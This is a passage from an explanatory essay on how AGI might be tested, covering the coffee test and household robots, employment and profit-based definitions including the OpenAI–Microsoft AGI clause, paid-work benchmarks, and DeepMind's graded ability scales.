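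The coffee must be to the householder's taste, so the robot has to ask. It then has to work out how to use the equipment, which might be a pod machine, a French press or a pan. Hall mentions pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, which may require the robot to model how the objects behave and correct its movements as it goes. It also has to plan on several levels, from the path of its hand to the order of the brewing steps. It serves the coffee in another room, so it must carry a full cup and remember the way. The robot may ask questions throughout, but nobody may help it physically.

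Hall thought the real advance would be using these abilities together, each at the right moment, without anyone having defined the task first. He did not think any one of them was the main difficulty. Researchers usually define the problem before their program starts work, but here "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". If every cup is dirty, for example, the robot has to notice this, see that it matters and wash one without being told to. The variety of homes serves much the same purpose as the judge's freedom to ask anything in Turing's game, since builders cannot prepare for a kitchen they have never seen.

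### Why a body might matter

The workshop's participants did not agree that an AGI needs a body. Adams and colleagues describe five other scenarios, and several of them do not require a body. In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn to play a game using only its picture and sound and an ordinary controller. Its developers do not know in advance which games it will play. A preschool scenario puts a robot, or a character in a virtual world, among blocks, balls and a circle of chairs, and compares it with a young child. In a third, the system works through the school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging whether an author is being fair. In a fourth, the system retells a story as a film sequence or describes a film in words.

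The last scenario enrols the system in a real high school class as a figure on a screen. It has to learn the material and get along with the other students, but it doesn't have to process video or keep its balance. If necessary, hidden staff can recognise speech and gestures for it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the argument that human intelligence develops in a richly equipped body and that AGI may have to do the same, but they let researchers work around the unsolved physical problems in the meantime.

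Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with objects and people as well as in what it says. Like Turing, he wanted to judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. But we usually also see other people catch things, recognise faces and find their way home, and Harnad saw no reason to ignore these abilities when judging a machine.

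Harnad also made an argument about meaning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each word defined by other unknown words, and would never learn what any of them meant. Harnad concluded that some words have to connect directly to things, through the ability to pick those things out by sight or touch. On this view, a system that has only processed text may write perfectly about kettles without its words referring to kettles.

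Language models have made the practical side of this argument look weaker. Text contains a great deal of usable information about kitchens, and many recent models also learn from images, which gives them at least some of the connection Harnad wanted. Passing the coffee test would not show whether their words have meaning in his sense. Physical work is still worth testing, however. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that engineers could more easily build machines that matched adults at draughts than machines that matched a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. If machines' abilities can be that uneven, a test of conversation alone may miss a large part of human competence.

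As a practical test, Harnad's shares a drawback with Turing's: it requires a machine to match human beings. A robot on wheels that made excellent coffee would fail Harnad's test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's furniture test avoids this problem. A machine looks at the parts and instructions of a flat-pack product, then controls a robot that assembles it. The result is easy to check, and the machine has to connect diagrams to real objects. But the box and instructions specify the task, so the machine has much less to discover than in a stranger's kitchen. In 2018 engineers in Singapore got two robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair, but the engineers programmed the order of the steps themselves, so the system didn't have to understand the instructions, which Marcus's test requires.

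### Robots that make coffee

Videos of robots doing housework are hard to interpret because the robot may be following a script, or a person may be steering it remotely, which is known as teleoperation. The research group Epoch AI excluded such robots when it assessed how well robots do household and other tasks. It looked at how often they succeed, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost to run, and how well they transfer to new places and objects. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific chores. For example, the company 1X launched Neo as a consumer-ready home robot while a person off to the side was steering it.

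In January 2024 the Californian company Figure released a video of its humanoid Figure 01 making coffee on request. The robot put a pod into a machine, closed the lid and pressed a button. Figure said the robot had learnt this by watching people, with about ten hours of training. The achievement was the learning method. The machine and the pod were already in front of the robot, and a pod machine measures and brews the coffee by itself. A single success on video also doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

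Other robots have completed more of the middle steps of Hall's protocol. *Being-0* (2025) describes a humanoid that takes a cup from a table, walks to a coffee machine, puts the cup in place and selects a drink on the display. The robot worked in its own laboratory and used a map with labelled rooms. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, making espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Memo fills the filter with ground coffee, presses it down, locks the filter into the machine, places a cup, starts the brewing and delivers the drink.

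A robotic arm at the University of Edinburgh, controlled by a system called ELLMER, came closer to the spirit of the test because it had to look for things. Ruaridh Mon-Williams, a doctoral student, led the work, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, according to the university's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025). The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes how the arm, which has seven movable joints, interprets a spoken request, examines its surroundings, searches for a mug, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and then measures and mixes the coffee. An arm on its own can't enter a house or serve a drink in another room. The photograph in the university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* also shows it pouring water into a cup that a person is holding,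 which is help that Hall's rules would forbid.

Researchers still treat the middle steps alone as a challenge. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, includes one in which the robot positions a cup, pours in beans, puts the bag back, operates the machine and retrieves the cup. The cup and beans are already at the machine when the task starts.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Working in an unfamiliar home is a different problem, and progress on it has been fast since 2025. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trains general models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe its recent model in *π0.7*. They trained it on human demonstrations, videos of people and robots' own attempts, including failures. Training on failures would normally teach a robot to repeat them, so they labelled each recording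 with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They can then instruct the robot to perform a task quickly, to a high standard and without mistakes. A second model generates images of what the scene should look like a moment later, because an instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. Without extra training for the task, it also operates an espresso machine about as well as models tuned specifically for it, though its main training may have included espresso-making. Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer is a better example of a new task. A person talked the robot through it one step at a time, and the researchers could then use the recorded coaching to train a higher-level model to do the task without the coach. Hall let his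 robot ask questions, so spoken coaching seems to be within his rules. But if the householder supplies every step, the robot hasn't shown that it can plan.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that it had kept out of the training data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and put them away, and made beds, and Figure did not adjust the system from house to house. In Figure's own comparison, a version trained first on a large dataset of human behaviour completed whole tasks 56% of the time, against 9% for a similar model without that training. Outside researchers have not yet reviewed these results.

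Apple has reported a higher figure of 91% for its HALO system, which it trained in 1,000 virtual homes and tested in real interiors the system had not encountered, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the two systems, because each company chose its own tasks. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reports that another company is already betting that humanoids can cope with the clutter of customers' homes well enough to provide a cleaning service.

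HomeBody, from Stanford and Caltech, connects a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, instead of training a model to control the robot's movements. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the researchers first send the robot to explore the kitchen, and Astra decides where it should look. The system builds a digital copy of the room from camera and laser measurements and uses it as its memory. Astra then chooses among five skills, such as opening a drawer and grasping, and specifies what to do and where, while a laptop computes the arm movements.

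In one task the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. Nobody told the robot where the medicine was, so it searched its stored images, found the right drawer, handed over the tablets and threw away a bad carton. When a grasp failed, the robot tried another grip or position, and if that didn't help, Astra made a new plan. The researchers have shown both tasks in a single laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still while Astra is processing, and the videos of the drawer play at up to fourteen times real speed.

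The table sets these robots against Hall's protocol.

| Robot | Setting | Made coffee? | Parts of Hall's protocol shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 01 (2024) | Machine and pod ready | Yes | Working a pod machine |
| Being-0 (2025) | Its own laboratory | Yes | Fetching a cup, working the machine |
| Edinburgh arm (2025) | Kitchen with unfamiliar drawers | Yes | Spoken request, finding a mug, preparing the drink |
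| Memo (2025) | Demonstration kitchen | Yes | Preparing and delivering the drink |
| π0.7 (2026) | Various, including unseen kitchens | Yes | Working the machine; following instructions in new rooms |
| Helix 2.5 (2026) | 30 unseen homes | No | Finding and handling objects in new rooms |
| HomeBody (2026) | One unseen laboratory kitchen | No | Exploring, finding supplies, handing them over |

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full protocol, with an unconnected householder, a conversation at the door and coffee served in another room. Robots have demonstrated most of the later steps separately, but usually a different robot performed each one. Those that made coffee usually did so in laboratories or demonstration kitchens, while Helix 2.5 and HomeBody did other chores in unfamiliar rooms. π0.7 comes closest to combining coffee-making with work in an unfamiliar room.

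Combining the steps is harder than it may look from the table. Suppose the protocol has six stages: knocking, getting invited in, finding the kitchen, finding the supplies, making the coffee and serving it. If a robot managed each stage 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would serve coffee in only about 53% of homes. To succeed in 90% of homes, it would need to manage each stage more than 98% of the time. Hall thought a ten-year-old who had spent a week watching and practising in different homes could do it in the vast majority of homes.

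Forecasts depend heavily on how strict the test is. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) gives 2034 as the median expert prediction for a robot that makes coffee in three unfamiliar settings without any mistakes, but does not identify the experts. In May 2026, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold put the chance of a pass before 2029 at 73%, but its description does not mention three settings or a ban on mistakes.

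### Would only a general learner pass?

Hall accepted that a builder could hand-code most of the skills needed to make coffee, but argued that nobody would bother, because anyone who only wanted coffee could build a coffeemaker into the robot much more cheaply. A builder could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but could not afford to program the movements for each one in every possible kitchen, with every kind of tin and scoop. Hall concluded that the only economical way to pass was to build a robot that could learn, and that such a robot could also learn "any similar domestic chore". Adams and colleagues leave out the point about the built-in coffeemaker but keep the conclusion, and add that cheating would be extremely difficult.

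People who want a robot to serve coffee do take the kind of shortcut that Hall described. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) reports on a robot barista made up of a talking Furhat robot, a laptop, a tablet and a Bluetooth coffee machine. The robot chats, takes the order, tells the customer to put their mug in the machine and starts the brewing, so it never has to find, grip or pour anything.

But Hall's argument assumes that the builder wants coffee, and the builder may instead want to pass the test. IBM had little practical need for a chess champion, but it paid to build Deep Blue, a very narrow machine, because beating Kasparov was worth the money. The coffee test is now famous enough that a company might pay for a narrow machine to pass it.

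Hall also wrote before it became common to train robots on recordings of people, which takes less work than hand-coding. A person performs a chore many times, directly or by steering the robot, and engineers train a network on the recordings. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. Sunday Robotics collects data from people doing real chores in $400 sensor gloves. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots completed almost all of them in the first three months. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes how Physical Intelligence took up his list as a "Robot Olympics".

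If a company recorded enough coffee-making in enough kitchens, its robot might pass the test but still be unable to make a bed. Hall would be right that the skill had to be learnt rather than hand-coded, but the robot wouldn't have learnt how to learn other things. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics similarly distinguishes a model that learns "transferable structure" from one that is "simply exploiting familiarity". His team used scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. Those hours are more than 250 times a forty-hour week of coffee practice, but the comparison is a little unfair to the robot because Hall's ten-year-old also has something like 50,000 waking hours of earlier experience to draw on.

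So far, the results from unfamiliar homes support Hall more than this objection suggests. Figure improved from 9% to 56% by first training on a broad record of human behaviour. The general π0.7 matched specialised models on the espresso machine. HomeBody needed no training data from the new kitchen because Astra already had relevant general knowledge, although engineers had supplied the five physical skills. Breadth does seem to be an efficient way to prepare a robot for an unfamiliar home. However, it need not match the breadth of a human mind, and Hall's own conclusion covers only domestic chores.

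An examiner could test his inference by having the householder ask the robot, after it has served the coffee, for something its makers had not prepared for, such as changing a light bulb or wrapping a present. Adams and colleagues recommend a few dozen related tasks in a setting that nobody has chosen in advance. They also warn of a "big switch statement", in which a builder joins many narrow programs together and has the system select the right one for each task. The best protection against this would be a request that was not on the list of tasks.

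### The person who cannot lift a kettle

The most obvious objection to the coffee test is that a person with severe paralysis can't make coffee but may be brilliant. If general intelligence required the ability to make coffee, we would have to say that this person lacks it, which would be false and insulting.

Defenders can reply, as Turing's defenders do, that passing the test is strong evidence of general intelligence but failing it proves nothing. Robots fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In HomeBody, for instance, the finger motors overheat after long use. But many people cite the coffee test to show that AGI has not arrived. If failure proves nothing, they can't count the absence of a coffee-making robot against a system that reasons and converses well. To do that, they would have to argue that AGI includes physical competence by definition, and then explain why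 the definition should apply to machines but not to people.

The test might be fairer if the machine could direct a human helper, as a paralysed person in a strange kitchen could by saying where to look, which button to try and when to stop pouring. The machine would see through a camera, and the helper would follow its instructions exactly and volunteer nothing. Its makers could not then blame a failure on poor robotic hands. This version would still test whether the machine could find the problems for itself, but not whether it could do the physical work.

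The less likely a robot without general intelligence is to pass the test, the stronger the evidence a pass provides. In 2009 such a pass seemed very unlikely, since nobody knew how to build even a narrow machine that could do it. It becomes more likely as more coffee-making is recorded for robots to train on. A pass by a robot trained mainly on such recordings would now be fairly weak evidence, while a pass by one that had never seen anyone make coffee would be much more impressive than the feat Wozniak thought impossible.

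## Degrees, jobs and profits as tests

### The robot college student

Goertzel also proposed a test based on universities' existing requirements. According to MIRI, he wrote in 2012 that he would accept that we had created an AGI once a robot could enrol at a university, take courses like any other student and graduate. He was offering a sufficient condition, so a robot without a degree might also be intelligent, as many people without one are. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel counted a robot that graduates among the relatively straightforward signs of human-level AGI, but thought that partial progress was harder to measure.

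A language model would probably find it much easier to pass a university's exams than to attend the university. A human student arrives knowing little of the course and learns it over several years before sitting the exams. If a model passed the final exams on its first day, we would learn what it had picked up in training, but not whether it could learn a new subject. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that human tests can mislead in this way, because their designers wanted to distinguish between people or judge a person's fitness for something. A university could avoid part of the problem by teaching the model material that did not exist when its training ended, such as a newly invented language or legal code.

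### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, which avoids Goertzel's difficulty with partial progress. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of this much larger test. The sample jobs in Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, include roofer's helper, paralegal and counselor, so he clearly did not mean office work alone.

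Nilsson also didn't require machines to replace anyone, only to be able to do the jobs. He thought many jobs would disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips had. This seems sensible, since a law or a trade union can keep people in work that a machine could do. But it makes the test somewhat less appealing, because someone now has to judge whether machines can do a job before any employer has risked money on them.

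MIRI suggests doing this with a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. The standard is a little unfair, because no single person could pass them all. MIRI answers that an unusually talented person might pass nearly any one of them after devoting a lifetime to it, and that an AGI should be able to train itself much faster. The exams would still have the weakness of the university finals, at least where they are mostly written.

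A more serious problem is that many narrow systems could pass the test together. Suppose engineers built a thousand programs, each for one of a thousand jobs. Machines could then do 100% of those jobs, yet none of the programs might be able to learn another job. In the same 2005 article, Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose, "educable" systems, which would start with a basic set of built-in abilities and could then learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that people do. He did not object to specialised programs as such. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) had predicted that programs with general, humanlike competence would use them as tools, much as people do.

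His measure doesn't capture this preference because it counts jobs regardless of how many systems do them. An examiner could capture it by giving one system a job that its builders had not prepared it for and allowing it the same training as a new employee. Ng's test, in which a judge invents the work, comes close to this.

### OpenAI's charter, word by word

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is probably the best-known definition of this kind. Nilsson required acceptable work, while OpenAI requires systems to outperform humans, though not in every kind of work. Because "systems" is plural, a large collection of narrow programs might satisfy the definition together.

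"Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most of the wages. In an economy of 60 carers earning $30,000 a year and 40 engineers earning $100,000, a machine that outperformed all the engineers and none of the carers would beat 40% of the workers but cover 69% of the wages. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, although most tests of AI at work leave it out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that the benchmarks lean towards programming and poorly match where employment and economic value are concentrated. A system could therefore average a very high score across such benchmarks without being tested on most work.

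The result also depends on when the list of work is drawn up. Most people worked on the land in 1800, and tractors and combine harvesters now outperform them at much of what they did, so by a list fixed then, we might have to call farm machinery AGI. If we keep updating the list, machines may never master all of it. Once a machine does a task well, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work that machines do badly, which then makes up more of what employers pay for. The list does seem to be changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and new combinations of skills are emerging as AI use grows.

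The definition leaves out cost. A system could outperform every lawyer at drafting contracts, but few firms would use it if it cost ten times as much as a lawyer. A cheap system that drafted slightly worse contracts than lawyers do might replace thousands of them without meeting the definition.

"Highly autonomous" needs some limit on supervision. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, describes settings that can require a person's approval before the model takes consequential actions. Human employees need approval for some things too, so this alone doesn't disqualify a machine. The limit should be on how much of a person's time the machine still takes. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect that very high scores on current tests of paid work would mean people spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, while the machine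 carries out the tasks. Such a machine could transform a profession without meeting the charter's definition.

### When the definition had to work in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on this definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), collects the companies' later statements. Under the arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed to be able to tell when that had happened.

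In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The documents said that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. They put those profits at about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure depends on that report.

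Profit is much easier to measure than "economically valuable work", but it has little to do with generality. Apple has earned roughly $100 billion in a single year without building an AGI. A company might also build a general system and give it away, or lose its profits to competitors with equally good systems. The reported wording still required judgment, since it referred to the ability to generate profits and not to profits already earned. The profit test makes more sense as a contract term, because it would have protected the investors until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay them everything they were due.

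In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first, so OpenAI could no longer end those rights on its own by declaring AGI. On February 27, 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

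Two months later they switched to fixed terms. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from that phrase that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads it the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, the claim no longer appeared to affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

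The companies may simply have wanted a more predictable deal, as Microsoft's announcement suggests. But both had good lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition, and they still moved from a profit figure to a panel of experts and finally to fixed dates.

### AI on paid work

Researchers have also begun to test AI directly on paid work, and their results can look contradictory. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, matched or beat human professionals on 84.9% of tasks in one benchmark and on 6.3% of projects in another.

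The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and is for GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the US economy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that OpenAI chose highly paid occupations in which at least 60% of the work is not physical, and that the professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for a client who wants medical equipment. Experts compare the machine's work with a human's without knowing which is which, and either prefer one or call it a tie, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work. The Decoder reports that in the first tests in 2025, the best models matched or beat the experts on about half of the tasks.

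The lower figure is for the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past client work from freelancers they hired through Upwork, together with the original instructions and files. After adding some work from other sources and filtering the collection, they had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. The average project had taken the professional 28.9 hours and cost about $633, though half cost $200 or less. Evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated if they judge that the machine's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides.

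At launch the best system automated 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, both models from the company Anthropic. Part of this rise may come from better test conditions. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report a total time limit of one hour. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a budget of at least $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average human price. This is an upper limit, since many attempts probably cost less than the cap, but it shows how a system can do some paid work well without being cheaper than a person.

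A third benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (2026), helps explain the gap between the other two. It contains 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives the AI access to the files and software a human would use. The table takes its February scores and average times from Brand and Burnham.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Average human time | Judges | Top score, February 2026 | Later score |
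|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | 29 hours | Human evaluators | 4% | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | Written by professionals | 2 hours | An AI with a checklist | 30% | – |
| GDPval | Written by professionals | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

The length of freelance projects does not seem to explain the difference in scores. The average project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. If a project were four such tasks in a row, and a model had an 85% chance of completing each one, it would complete about 52% of projects (0.85⁴), far more than 6%. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all but are much harder for AI than those in GDPval. The Center for AI Safety found that success within the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer.

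The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects mostly need images, video, sound or 3D models, and the systems worked on a Linux desktop that cannot run standard programs such as Photoshop. Among the failures that Scale Labs examined, 45.6% involved poor quality, sometimes "child-like" work, and 35.7% were incomplete. The amount of irrelevant material matters too. GDPval supplies little beyond what the task needs, while APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among unrelated projects. APEX-Agents also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so its scores may understate how well AI would do on ordinary office work. Choosing hard tasks can lower scores a great deal. On the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which covers more than a thousand professional tasks, AI agents fully pass less than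 1% on average.

None of this makes either of GPT-5.5's scores wrong, but to know whether it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", someone would have to decide how much of each kind of work the economy contains, and then add the physical jobs that all three benchmarks leave out.

### Can employers be fooled?

The best reason for using work as a test is that employers have to live with the results. A judge in Turing's game only talks to a machine for five minutes, but an employer who hires a bad accountant will eventually have trouble with the tax office. Work still has to be checked carefully, as one of GPT-5.5's freelance projects shows. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but anyone who opened its 3D model would see that it was crude and had no textures. The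 Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

Employers can still be wrong for a while, and their decisions are hard to interpret from outside. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Some of those companies may have wanted to cut costs anyway and cited AI because it made them look better than weak sales would. To count the cuts as passes of the employment test, we would need to know that machines took over the work and were still doing it acceptably months later.

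We cannot learn this from the benchmarks either. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three, the AI gets one set of instructions and submits one set of results, with no chance to clarify what the client wants or respond to feedback. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work such as tutoring and customer service because it requires direct contact with clients. A person who could do excellent work only under these conditions might make a good freelancer but would struggle to keep most jobs.

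The worry about a crowd of narrow programs looks less pressing than it did in 2005. GPT-5.5 earned its GDPval score as one general model across 44 occupations. In the early runs of the Remote Labor Index, the systems could use separate programs to generate images, speech and video, but a general model decided when to use them, much as Nilsson predicted in 1995. His hope for educable systems is harder to check because every task in these benchmarks starts afresh. A model that learns nothing from its first hundred projects can therefore score as well as one that would have improved with each.

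## Lists of abilities and scores across them

Each test so far requires an impressive performance that is meant to indicate general ability. But a machine can keep up a conversation without reasoning much, and it can finish a freelance project without remembering the previous one. Many researchers therefore prefer to name the abilities directly. They understand generality as breadth, so they think a definition should list what a general intelligence can do and state how many of those abilities a system needs, and at what level.

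Introductions to AI often describe general intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, learn, communicate in ordinary language, and combine these skills to reach a goal. Hardly anyone would object to an item on this list, partly because the list is so vague. A chess program plans, in a sense, and a spam filter learns. Applying the list requires a standard for each ability and a rule for systems that meet only some of the standards.

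### Fourteen areas of competence

Adams and colleagues, whose roadmap includes the coffee test, drew up a much longer list of 14 areas: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (using a body and tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each area has several parts. Memory, for example, covers working, episodic, implicit, semantic and procedural memory. Sympathy and empathy appear under emotion and again under modelling oneself and others, so the areas overlap.

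They meant the list as a rough aid for inventing test tasks, not as a definition, and they thought that cognitive science gave too little guidance to make it complete. A researcher who starts with a particular test environment tends to choose tasks that suit it, and a broad list helps show what is missing. They also chose not to put the areas in order, because some builders start with perception and movement while others start with language and inference.

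Even so, they thought that a full AGI must have certain competencies. They would hesitate to call a system human-level if it could not form a new concept when it needed one, even if it answered questions far better than Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy. They also repeated a warning from AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design with some of the required capabilities may be impossible to extend to the others, so a system with seven of the 14 competencies is not necessarily halfway to AGI.

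### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale that supplies the missing standards. Their paper, "Levels of AGI", rates a system on two dimensions, which *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Performance is how the system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The five levels above "no AI" are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone.

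Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, but not physical tasks such as making coffee. They grade autonomy separately, so a system that waits for instructions at every step could be AGI on their scale but not under OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers don't hire random people for most jobs, so skilled people are the natural comparison. This makes "competent AGI" a demanding level, because a system has to match the median translator at translating, the median programmer at programming, and so on across a wide range of work, which no single person could do. Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the paper rates existing systems as "emerging", not yet "competent".

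The scale is coarser for breadth than for performance, with only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and propose gradations for each. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column to the levels table, "broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains.

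The two columns are coarser than the definition behind them. If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, it comes in degrees. One system might be competent at 300 tasks out of a thousand and another at 700. Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks make a "wide range", or who should choose the thousand tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions stay with a laboratory that builds the systems it would be rating.

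### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that included Morris and Shane Legg published a more detailed scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several of these together, much like the final item on the short list.

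An examiner would give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system beats. The comparison group has changed since 2023 and is now a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system could therefore beat the group's median at writing contracts and still fall far short of the median lawyer.

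Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the ten results as a profile instead of combining them into one score. In their three examples, a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Most people would not beat the median on all ten faculties. By definition, half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger. A system with this profile would beat half the sample on each faculty, though not the same half each time.

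All three profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate for the purpose, because they leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because developers may have trained their systems on the public ones.

### A definition borrowed from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives real systems a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on the theory of intelligence that the paper uses.

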